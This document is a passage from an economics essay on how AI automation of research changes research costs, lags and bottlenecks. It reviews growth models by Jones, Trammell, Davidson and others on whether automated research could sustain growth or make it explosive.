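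Rapidly falling prices can be a reason to postpone research. With r − g at 12%, waiting a year reduces a project's value by about 11%. If AI does all the work and its price falls 13-fold over that year, waiting saves 92% of the cost. A project worth $10 million that costs $5 million today would gain from the delay, but one worth more than about eight times its current cost is better started now.

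### Experiments run by AI

Laboratories have to pay for chemicals, instruments and bench work as well as for the time scientists spend thinking. Autonomous laboratories could reduce several of these costs at once because AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out.

In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested automated research on cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. The AI model GPT-5 designed a batch of reaction mixtures, Ginkgo's robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and about 36,000 mixtures, more than any human team would want to prepare by hand, the cost of making a test protein was $422 a gram, 40% below the previous best of $698. But this was applied research, since the model was searching for a cheaper recipe with a clear measure of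 success, and people still had to supply and supervise the robots. The cost per gram of protein also doesn't show the cost per experiment, and few autonomous laboratories publish a full figure for the latter that includes robots and staff.

*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on these laboratories and found that AI typically reached a given result with about a sixth as many experiments as a comparison method. The comparison method was often simple, such as choosing experiments at random, and a good scientist would probably do better than that. In 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University reported that their autonomous laboratory collected at least ten times as much data as earlier ones by measuring chemical reactions continuously instead of waiting for each to finish. They compared it only with other autonomous laboratories, so the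 gain over human practice could be larger or smaller.

AI can also lower the cost of experiments that people carry out. In late 2025, GPT-5 suggested changes to a standard method of copying DNA in bacteria, and scientists at Red Queen Bio tested them. The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. A better method can save money in every laboratory that uses it, but copying DNA is usually a small part of a biology project.

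Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into choosing a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They think AI has so far shown the most promise in design. Better designs save money on testing because fewer fail. Predicted protein structures help biologists in this way, letting them start from a prediction instead of spending months determining a structure in the laboratory.

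Results are harder to check in the laboratory than in mathematics. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their autonomous laboratory had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists re-examined the data and concluded that it had found no new materials, partly because its software had misinterpreted the measurements that identify a compound. No program can verify a chemical in three minutes, as Lean can verify a proof, so a fast laboratory may also produce mistakes that take experts a long time to find.

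Like mathematics, research on existing data can be done without new experiments. Kosmos, an AI system released in late 2025, reads papers and analyses a dataset for up to 12 hours. A run costs about $200, and some scientists who used it estimated that a run did several months' worth of their own work. Independent scientists checked statements from its reports and found about 79% of them accurate. The $200 does not cover collecting the data or finding the errors.

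### How much free reasoning can save

Suppose reasoning makes up 60% of a project's cost and experiments make up the rest. If AI makes reasoning free, the funder still pays the other 40%, so the total cost falls only 2.5-fold. A 13-fold fall in the price of reasoning already cuts the total 2.2-fold, so all later falls together add very little.

The table shows the largest possible saving for different kinds of project. The last column gives the value of r − g at which a project with a 20-year lag would be as good an investment after the saving as it was before the saving, when r − g was 2%.

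| Reasoning's share of cost | Largest possible fall in total cost | r − g that this would offset |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5-fold | 3.6% |
| 80% | 5-fold | 5.2% |
| 90% | 10-fold | 7.1% |
| 98% | 50-fold | 12.4% |

Free reasoning alone would offset a rise to 12% only if reasoning made up nearly 98% of the cost. Only mathematics and similar theoretical work, including much of theoretical computer science, come close. Even there, the saving applies best to questions already stated precisely. Finding good questions and understanding long proofs still take experts' time.

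Simulation and the analysis of existing data have probably become much cheaper too, though researchers have to pay to check the results. In fields that rely on many small, quick experiments, such as parts of chemistry and molecular biology, testing could become cheaper as well as reasoning. If AI made reasoning free in the 60% example and also cut the cost of experiments to a sixth, the project would cost one-fifteenth as much. That would offset a rise in r − g from 2% to about 8%. No autonomous laboratory has yet demonstrated a saving of this size across a whole basic research project.

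AI has lowered the total cost much less for research where most of the money goes to large instruments, long studies of animals or people, or fieldwork. The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion. AI can help astronomers decide where to point it and interpret its images, but they still needed to build and launch a telescope to take those images.

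## Research steps that stay slow after automation

A large telescope takes years and billions of dollars to build. Laboratory animals take time to grow, patients take time to recover or relapse, and industries take time to adopt new methods. If AI speeds up only the thinking, the research lag, L, shrinks much less than the thinking time does.

Suppose a 20-year lag consists of 8 years of thinking (such as reading, theorising and analysing data) and 12 years of experiments, trials and adoption. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, it takes 0.8 years and the lag falls to 12.8 years. Even if the thinking were instant, the lag would be 12 years.

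In an economy growing at 30%, with θ in the Ramsey rule at 2, r − g is 32%. Faster thinking then raises the delay factor, e^(−(r−g)L), tenfold, from 0.0017 to 0.017. In an economy growing at 2%, the factor is 0.45 even without help from AI. A discovery that would bring in $10 billion a year at today's scale would be worth about $520 million in the fast economy with faster thinking and $52 million without it, compared with $112 billion in the slow economy.

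| What AI speeds up | Research lag | Delay factor at r − g = 4% | At 12% | At 32% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 years | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.0017 |
| Thinking, tenfold | 12.8 years | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.017 |
| Thinking, without limit | 12 years | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.021 |
| Thinking, tenfold, and the rest, twofold | 6.8 years | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Every step, eightfold | 2.5 years | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.45 |

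The delay factor depends only on r − g multiplied by L, so a higher r − g does not increase the share of value lost to waiting if the lag shrinks in proportion. If r − g rose eightfold, from 4% to 32%, and every step became eight times faster, the delay factor would stay the same, because 4% × 20 years and 32% × 2.5 years both equal 0.8. The discovery would still fall in value from $112 billion to $14 billion, because the fast economy also discounts the later years of benefit more heavily. But if the research also cost an eighth as much, the project would be as good an investment as before.

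A high rate also makes shortening the remaining slow steps much more valuable. Cutting a year from a clinical trial raises a discovery's value by 4% when r − g is 4%, and by 38% when r − g is 32%.

### How slow tasks hold back fast ones

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) calculated how much faster research could go if AI became vastly better at some tasks but not at others. His model treats research as a collection of tasks, such as choosing a question, collecting data and writing code. People can do all of these tasks, while machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do only some. A research team divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make the fastest progress.

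The effect of automating some research tasks depends on how the tasks combine. Jones pointed out in a 2026 talk that a rocket without an engine will not fly, however good its other parts are, so he uses averages in which the weakest tasks count for more. One is the harmonic mean, which averages the time each task takes instead of its speed. If a team performs at a level of 1 on half its tasks and 1 million on the other half, its ordinary average is about 500,000, but its harmonic mean is just under 2, because making half the tasks almost instant only halves the average time.

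In simpler notation than Jones uses, the limit is

largest possible speed-up = (1/w)^k

where w is the share of the original budget that went to tasks AI has not improved. The exponent k depends on how strong the bottlenecks are, and equals 2 for the harmonic mean.

Labour accounts for about two-thirds of R&D spending in the United States. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, while people got no better at theirs, w would be ⅔ and research would become 1.5² = 2.25 times as fast. The team would gain a factor of 1.5 in two ways. It could spend the money that used to go to machines on the remaining tasks, and so do 1.5 times as much work on them. Each hour of that work would also achieve 1.5 times as much, because the team would have all the machine help it could want.

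The limit may be lower than 2.25 because much of the machine budget goes to buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI improves only half of the machine tasks, w is ⅚ and the limit is 1.44.

If researchers had to do their tasks in fixed proportions, such as ten hours of analysis for every experiment, k would be 1 and the limit would fall from 2.25 to 1.5. With weaker bottlenecks, k could be 3, which would raise the limit to 3.4. The same exponent affects costs. A project that spends 60% of its budget on reasoning becomes at most 2.5 times cheaper if it still needs every experiment. At k = 2, it could become 6.25 times cheaper, because researchers could make the same progress with more reasoning and fewer experiments.

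AI raises the limit much further by taking over tasks that people do now. With k at 2 and infinitely productive machines, research becomes at most 4 times as fast if AI takes over a quarter of human tasks, 9 times as fast if it takes over half, and 225 times as fast if it takes over 90%. Jones calculates that a tenfold speed-up requires AI to do about half of human research tasks, however capable it is. Machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now for a tenfold speed-up if AI took over 60% of those tasks, and about ten times as productive if it took over 80%.

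The evidence for k = 2 comes from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found bottlenecks in every field, and the harmonic mean fitted the typical field. But they compared teams made up of different people, and machines' contributions might combine differently.

Statistical software can analyse a million observations in seconds, which would take a person a lifetime by hand. Jones doubts that economists' understanding of the economy now advances ten times faster as a result, though he admits that such progress is hard to measure.

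The limit, like the cost savings, should differ greatly between fields. The share w could get close to zero in pure mathematics and software design, but it would stay high in drug development and particle physics, which depend on experiments.

Jones's limits apply to progress per dollar, and they probably overstate how much automation can shorten the research lag. Part of the gain they allow comes from spending more on the slow tasks, which can buy more interviews or test tubes but cannot make a patient's fifth year of survival arrive sooner. Without that part, the limit depends only on the share of time that cannot be shortened, as in Amdahl's law, a rule about the speed of computer systems. If nothing can shorten 12 of the 20 years, the whole process can be at most 1.67 times as fast.

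### From question to test

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl locate the slow tasks more precisely. They treat research productivity as a product of four numbers, one for each stage of a project:

research productivity = question × idea × design × testing

The table compares two industries at each stage, using examples from Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*.

| Stage | A new drug | A new computer chip |
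|---|---|---|
| Question | Which malfunctioning protein to target | How fast the chip should be, and for what use |
| Idea | How a drug could act on that protein | Which overall architecture to use |
| Design | Which molecule to choose, from about 10^60 | How to lay out billions of transistors |
| Testing | Clinical trials, over 10 years and about $2 billion | Manufacturing the chip and checking its reliability |

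At the design stage, AI can screen billions of molecules, and it can lay out a chip's circuits in hours instead of months. Clinical trials are now the bottleneck for new drugs. Chip companies still have to decide what to build, then manufacture and test it.

The slowest stage can be decisive because the other stages can improve only so much. Without those ceilings, multiplying the four numbers would mean that a hundredfold improvement in design made research a hundred times as productive, even if testing stayed the same. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of getting through each stage, so it succeeds about 6% of the time. Perfect questions, ideas and designs would raise its chances to 50%, and only better testing could raise them further.

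Testing capacity also limits research. A laboratory that can test ten molecules a year will test ten whether AI proposes twenty or two million. Better proposals increase how many of the ten work, but the gains end when nearly all of them do.

Agrawal and colleagues also expect people to remain necessary at the earlier stages, because those often depend on judgement. They describe an experiment in which an algorithm altered photographs of people under arrest to make them look more like those whom judges release before trial. Human viewers compared the original and altered pictures and described the differences. The two that stood out were how well-groomed the people looked and how full their faces were. The algorithm had found a pattern that people could easily miss, but people had to turn it into a hypothesis.

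That division of labour may not last. Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI will struggle with judgement for about ten years, but recent mathematical proofs make that assumption look less safe, at least in mathematics. Even if AI's judgement improved, clinical trials would still take as long as they do now.

In software, by contrast, AI can also do the testing on a computer. Oettl notes that AI can go through all four stages thousands of times without doing anything in the physical world.

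Adoption can take even longer than testing. Early electric motors did little for factories whose machines all ran off a central steam-powered shaft. The large gains came 30 to 40 years after the motors arrived, once owners had built single-storey factories around them. If an AI invented a better motor, the large gains would still come only after people built factories to suit it.

### Whether more researchers can save time

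Some slow work would go faster if more researchers shared it, and automation could provide millions of them. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026) argues that only a limited number can be useful at once.

If two research teams do the same work, the second adds almost nothing. The idea production function allows for some duplication through its exponent λ, but it sets no limit on the speed of progress, so enough researchers could make any amount of progress in ten minutes. With λ at ½, for example, a million times as many researchers make technology advance a thousand times as fast.

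Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers using today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to think of improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but they would need to build the simulator first.

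In his model, useful research effort is limited to the smaller of the effort available and the amount that existing tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together. He calls these tools parallelisation technology. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is one example, because it lets a project make good use of more computing power at once. Better tools raise the limit, but inventing them is also research and is subject to the same limit.

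Research on AI itself has two such limits. First, training a model involves long chains of calculations, each of which has to wait for the one before. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten a single run. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. But copies of one model share its biases. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

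What happens after AI has automated research depends on how fast the cap rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If the cap rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual models still apply, and progress becomes explosive whenever they predict that it will.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the general level of technology, progress still becomes explosive, but it takes longer.
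- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

Nobody knows which case is realistic. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than the cap, so we can learn little about the cap from past growth. He proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same well-defined problem, such as finding a more efficient way to train NanoGPT, a small language model. Each group would have the same amount of time, since a group that worked longer might slow down only because it had already found the easy improvements. The results would show at what point extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, and how far that point moves with better coordination tools.

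OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, in which about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, cannot replace such an experiment, because a single project doesn't show whether 1,000 agents would have needed ten times as long or hardly any longer.

Some physical research has a firmer limit, which is the time needed to observe results. More laboratories can follow more patients, but a study that follows each patient for ten years still takes at least ten years.

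### Where scientists say they are stuck

Scientists already report delays at the later stages. In a September 2026 paper, Codreanu and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT FutureTech and several universities, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week would allow about 20% more work.

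About 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The journalist Peter Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that physical experiments or data collection held up nearly a quarter, and closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

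Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them checking its work. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share. They may have to check an answer by running an experiment, the slow step that AI was meant to help with.

These are scientists' own estimates, and it is hard to know how long a task would have taken without AI. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The survey did not measure the quality of the untested hypotheses, although Codreanu told Gamble that many seemed worth considering.

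A laboratory that tests ten hypotheses a year may discover more if it can choose them from a thousand instead of twenty, so a longer backlog does not necessarily slow science. But the laboratory has to choose well, and about half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to take on safer projects. A shift to safer projects would especially hurt basic research, where the most valuable results are often surprises.

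Usage records avoid some of the problems of self-report. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions, and PyTorchKR's detailed Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gives the main figures. Collecting data takes up 29% of scientists' research time but only about 12% of their sessions with Claude. Scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks that AI is least able to do, which includes most physical work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a similar study by OpenAI researchers, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.

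Anthropic's researchers, including Benjamin Jones, also estimated that in statistics and computer science, current AI could roughly double research output, and automating every non-physical step could raise it 15- or 16-fold. In Jones's formula with k = 2, a 16-fold limit means that the tasks that AI doesn't automate took a quarter of the budget before automation.

The researchers present these figures as scenarios, not forecasts, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. The language model that sorted the sessions by task also misclassified about three in ten invented conversations in a test.

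### How physical steps could get shorter

AI could help to shorten experiments and trials even if it does not carry them out. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that where experiments limit the pace of research, AI can still compare earlier results with far more hypotheses than a person could, and so make the next experiment more informative.

Suppose the 12 slow years consist of six two-year experiments, each of which depends on the one before. If better planning makes three of them unnecessary, the lag falls by six years, although no experiment runs faster. Together with tenfold faster thinking, this would cut the 20-year lag to 6.8 years, and at r − g = 32% the delay factor would rise to 0.11. That is about 70 times its original value, but still only a quarter of the slow economy's 0.45.

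In autonomous laboratories, AI has often reached a given result with about a sixth as many experiments as a simpler method. If a laboratory would have run those experiments at the same time, though, needing fewer of them saves money but little time.

Robots save time when people would otherwise prepare samples one by one. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated research systems, told Hall that robots can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive.

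Simulation can replace some tests, as it already does in much of engineering. It works best where scientists know the underlying rules or have plenty of data. In biology, the data needed to train a good simulation are often scarce, and collecting them takes more experiments.

Surrogate measures, which stand in for an outcome that takes longer to observe, have the best evidence behind them. In Budish and colleagues' data, long survival times did not discourage trials for blood cancers, probably because regulators accept blood cell counts as a surrogate. AI might find more such measures by searching medical records for early signs of later illness.

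Surrogates can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. Researchers then ran a large trial and found that patients on two of the drugs were more likely to die than those on a placebo. The drugs' effect on heartbeats had made the trial seem unnecessary, but researchers would not have discovered the harm without it.

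Covid-19 vaccines are a well-known case of people shortening the physical steps of research. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators in several countries had authorised a vaccine by the end of that year. Companies overlapped stages of testing and began manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. In a fast-growing economy where the interest rate is well above the growth rate, many more discoveries would justify the expense of speeding up testing and production in this way.

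But the vaccines also drew on decades of earlier basic research, and Covid-19 was so widespread that a few months were enough to see who caught it. Researchers would have to wait much longer to see whether a drug prevents dementia 20 years after people take it.

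## When automated research sustains or accelerates growth

Slow experiments limit how much AI can speed up a single project, but an economy can keep growing with slow projects if it runs enough of them. Total research effort has to rise fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Explosive growth also requires each advance to lead to a bigger one. Growth models differ much less on whether automation could sustain growth than on whether, and how soon, it could make growth explosive.

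### How machines could replace a growing workforce

In the idea production function, technology grows steadily only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of technology. The steady-growth condition is therefore:

growth rate of technology = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research effort

If λ is 1 and β is 3, roughly the values for the US economy, research effort must grow by 6% a year for technology to grow by 2% a year. This result does not depend on the choice of λ, because past data determine only the ratio of λ to β. If λ were ½, the same data would imply a β of 1.5, and effort would still have to grow by 6% a year.

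A country whose research workforce has stopped growing cannot meet this condition with people alone. If AI did all the research, research effort would depend on how much the country spent on computing and how much research each dollar bought. If the economy grows by 2% a year and spends a constant share of its output on automated research, that spending also grows by 2% a year, and better chips and software have to supply the other 4%.

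Chips alone could supply that, because their β is only about 0.2, so their progress would slow gradually. If the number of chip designers never rose again, the yearly improvement would take about 110 years to fall from its historical 35% to 4%, assuming chips did not reach a physical limit first. Automating the rest of research could therefore keep growth going for a long time, even if people still designed the chips.

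Partial automation would only delay the fade in growth. If people always had to do the tasks that now take up a tenth of the research budget, unlimited AI help with everything else would make research at most 100 times as fast, according to Benjamin Jones's formula for bottlenecks with k at 2. An economy that needed 6% more research effort every year to sustain its growth would use up that gain in about 77 years.

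### The condition for explosive growth

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones started the recent work on explosive growth with *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, producing goods and finding ideas both consist of many tasks, which machines gradually take over from people. An economy can use its output to build more machines but not more people. As Jones and Tonetti (2026) summarize the result in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but any tasks left to people may hold it back.

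Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out how much automation explosive growth would require. Their model separates the production of goods and services from three kinds of research: software, hardware (computer chips) and general research, which covers all other technology. AI labour, the amount of work AI can do, grows when companies buy more computers, when chips improve, and when better software gets more out of each chip.

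Imagine that AI labour rises by 1%, and follow the effects until they come back to AI labour:

- If AI does a share f_S of software research, effort there rises by f_S percent. By the steady-growth condition with λ at 1, software eventually gets better by f_S/β_S percent.
- In the same way, chips get better by f_H/β_H percent.
- If AI does a share f_Y of the work that people used to do in production, output rises by f_Y percent once the economy has built the machinery to go with the extra labour.
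- If AI does a share f_A of general research, technology improves by f_A/β_A percent. Output rises by more than that, because a richer economy also builds more ordinary machinery. Dividing by labour's share of income, 1 − α, accounts for this.

Better software and chips add to AI labour directly, which is the technological feedback loop. Extra output adds to it by paying for more computers, which is the economic feedback loop and also drives growth in *GATE*. Growth becomes explosive if the original 1% leads to more than another 1%:

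f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)β_A) > 1

The table shows how much each kind of automation adds to the sum when it is complete, using the paper's values for β and a labour share of about 0.6.

| What AI automates completely | β | Amount added to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Production of goods and services | – | 1 |
| Software research | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.54 |

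If AI automated everything, the sum would be 7.54, so automating about 13% of each of the four would pass the threshold. If AI automated only software and hardware research, it would need to automate 17% of each, and if it automated only hardware research, 20%.

Fully automating general research adds only about 0.5, so it could not make growth explosive by itself. It could still sustain growth while people kept improving computers. If chips and software together improved by 2% a year, the same arithmetic gives output growth of about 2.3% a year. (This is easier than the earlier requirement of 4% because it counts the additional machinery that a richer economy builds.)

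Most basic research also falls under general research. The model does not separate basic from applied work, and it counts both a new theory of superconductivity and a better detergent as technology, so it cannot show whether a shortage of basic knowledge would slow growth.

### How much depends on chips and software

In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work everywhere else, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. A singularity here is a date at which the equations make output infinite. Fully automating software research brings the sum exactly to the threshold of 1, and automating 5% of other work raises it to about 1.33.

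If β for software were 1.5 instead of 1, the sum would be 0.99 and growth would not be explosive. The evidence on β is too weak to rule that out. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collected estimates of how quickly AI training becomes more efficient, which range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort at AI companies roughly triples each year, as they assume, a tenfold yearly gain implies a β of about 0.5, and a 2.5-fold gain implies 1.2.

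The low thresholds of 13%, 17% and 20% depend even more on the value of β for hardware. If it were 0.4 instead of 0.2, AI would have to do 40% of hardware research, instead of 20%, for automating hardware research alone to cause explosive growth. The estimate of 0.2 also comes from a period when engineers could keep making transistors smaller, and a physical limit on chips would raise β sharply.

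In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) treats a singularity, where output becomes infinite on a particular date, as a sign that the model must stop applying before that date. He also shows that a singularity requires the time for each trip around the feedback loop to shrink toward zero. If each generation of AI takes at least some minimum time to develop the next, capabilities can grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite on a particular date. For example, if each round of chip improvements took at least a year, six years would allow at most six rounds.

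Automating production might matter more than automating research. Complete automation of production brings the sum in the condition to 1 even without automated research, because machines can then build more machines without more people. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews many models and similarly concludes that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate, while automating research might not transform growth unless production were automated too.

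Their review also considers whether natural resources would prevent this. If land and other fixed resources earned 5% of income and machines earned the rest, long-run growth would be 20 times the growth rate of technology. Today, machines earn about a third of income and the multiple is about 1.5. If technology improved by 1.3% a year, growth would therefore rise from about 2% to 26%. Even slow progress in research would add a lot to growth in such an economy.

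### The case that weak links slow everything down

The simplest form of the condition assumes that plenty of work on one task can make up for too little on another. Economists measure how well it can do so with the elasticity of substitution. The condition implies an elasticity of 1, which means an economy can compensate for a scarce task without limit by doing more of the others. Below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones limit total output. Jones and Tonetti call these scarce tasks weak links and set the elasticity at 0.3.

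They calculate how much richer an economy would be if some tasks became free and unlimited while the rest stayed the same:

gain in output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of the economy and σ is the elasticity (not the σ for the importance of ideas in Charles Jones's simplest model). Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. All cognitive work makes up about a third, and an unlimited supply of it would raise output by less than a fifth. This last estimate depends heavily on σ, and at an elasticity of 0.75 output would more than triple.

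Studies of how well machines in general substitute for workers usually find an elasticity of substitution below 1. One review puts the average at 0.3, and recent studies find 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because these estimates also reflect companies' ability to switch a task from people to machines.

The share of US business income that goes to computers is also good evidence that strong bottlenecks limited what past computers could contribute. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power became vastly more plentiful. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would have used so much more of it that its share would have risen. AI can do more kinds of work than those computers could, so it may face fewer bottlenecks.

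Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 for both research and production. This is equivalent to a k of about 1.4 in Benjamin Jones's formula, a more pessimistic assumption than the value of 2 that fitted research teams.

### Slow and fast versions of the same future

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the slow one, AI continues the pattern of automation in US private business since 1950, with machines' productivity at a typical task growing 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. In the fast one, the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, where the gap in growth rates was 9.5 points. In both, new ideas lead to more automation, and automation helps produce new ideas.

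In the slow future, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. The 2026 essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* quotes the same paper's projection that output will be 4% higher by 2040. By 2060, incomes are 13% higher than under steady growth. In the fast future, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

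Their model also has a threshold of 1 for the strength of its feedback. The slow future has a strength of 0.95, just below the threshold. With a population growing by 1% a year, growth would eventually reach 19% a year, but so slowly that hardly anyone alive today would notice. The fast future has a strength of 2.06, but it takes about 40 years to explode, compared with six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, where the strength is only 1.33.

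Much of that difference comes from the starting speed. Jones and Tonetti give a rough rule for the time until an explosion:

years = 1 ÷ ((strength − 1) × starting growth rate)

With a strength of 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2% a year, the rule gives 23 years until the explosion, which weak links extend to about 40. Software that triples in efficiency every year grows at a continuous rate of 110%, so even a strength of 1.33 would give less than three years. A model that starts from the whole economy will therefore tend to predict a much later explosion than one that starts from AI research.

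If people must always do a small share of essential tasks, growth does not explode in either future. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, even unlimited automation of 95% of tasks would make the economy only about 3.6 times as rich. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining 5%, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Their examples of such tasks include looking after a confused patient with dementia overnight and rewiring an old building.

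They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, while growth stayed roughly steady. This history makes it harder to believe that automating 13% of tasks would be enough for an explosion. The 13% isn't directly comparable with the historical estimates, though, because Davidson and colleagues count only work by AI, and most other machines improve much more slowly than chips and software do.

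The estimates of past automation are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". Halving the estimated rate of automation would reduce machines' estimated productivity advantage in private business from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. There would then be very little evidence for the slow future they project, although the argument about weak links would still hold.

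Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. His slides for a May 2026 talk of the same title include a fast scenario in which growth reaches 13%, a figure that the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates to 2040. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by then because they think automation will happen sooner than Jones assumes.

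Davidson and colleagues also considered bottlenecks and found that they do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. Jones and Tonetti would agree that growth can explode once machines have taken over the last weak links. The two groups disagree mainly about how long that will take and whether any essential tasks will remain unautomated.

### If extra research goes into new products

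*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, by Philip Trammell, describes another family of growth models, which imply that automated research may be unnecessary to sustain growth and might not accelerate it much. In these models, companies develop more products as the population rises, so the number of researchers per product stays about the same. This offers a different explanation for why the United States does far more research than it used to without growing faster.

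Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, and ten researchers can improve a product by 2% a year. If the numbers of researchers and products both double, each product still improves by 2% a year. Consumers gain from the greater variety, but only once. If the number of researchers stops growing, improvement continues at 2% a year, whereas it would fade under the idea production function with β above zero.

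The history of chips and crops seems to contradict this, since Bloom and colleagues found that improving a single product took more and more research. But when a product became too hard to improve, a company could replace it with a new one that still had easy improvements left. Research productivity would then fall within each product without falling across the economy.

Trammell found a serious problem with most of these models. If progress on a product never gets harder, concentrating all researchers on fewer and fewer products would make growth explosive even without AI. Almost all of them imply that an economy could produce unlimited output in very little time this way. Any country or large company could have tried this, so it is hard to believe that they all missed the opportunity.

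One solution is to assume that a product can benefit from only so much research at once, an assumption similar to the limits on parallel work in Trammell's other model. Adding millions of automated researchers would then do little to improve existing products, and most of them would be useful only for developing new ones.

Even so, growth could accelerate if AI also automated production. Robots would build more robots, and each generation would build the next one faster. The growth rate would keep rising, perhaps slowly, without a singularity. The other solution, which Trammell considers much less plausible, is that the economy has been extremely wasteful. AI researchers that coordinated well could then bring very fast growth just by concentrating their effort.

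Trammell thinks ideas getting harder to find explains most, but not all, of the fall in research productivity. He worries that people who study AI rely too heavily on models with β above zero. These models imply that a shortage of researchers holds growth back, so they predict large gains from automated researchers.

### A century of progress in a decade

Growth could speed up greatly without a singularity. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in under a decade. They observe that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI does about as much cognitive work as people, the combined total will start to grow at close to AI's rate.

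Three trends support the estimate of AI's growth. The computing used to train leading models has increased about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Together, these two trends raise the effective computing behind the best models more than tenfold a year. Improvements after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, add perhaps another threefold gain.

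The idea production function gives a rough estimate of the research effort needed to make a century of technological progress in a decade. Technology would have to grow by 20% a year instead of 2%. With λ at 1 and β at 3, effort would have to rise tenfold at once, then by a further 60% a year to maintain that growth as ideas got harder to find. After ten years, effort would be about 4,000 times its original level, an average increase of 2.3-fold a year. If λ were ½ and β were 1.5, effort would have to rise 40,000-fold over the decade, or 2.9-fold a year.

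AI's capacity for cognitive work could therefore grow far more slowly than it does now and still meet the requirement. The argument is weaker where it treats cognitive work as all of research effort, because people account for only about two-thirds of US research spending. If AI supplied unlimited research labour and nothing else changed, research would become at most nine times as fast if k is 2, and about five times as fast at Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3. Both figures are below tenfold, even without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

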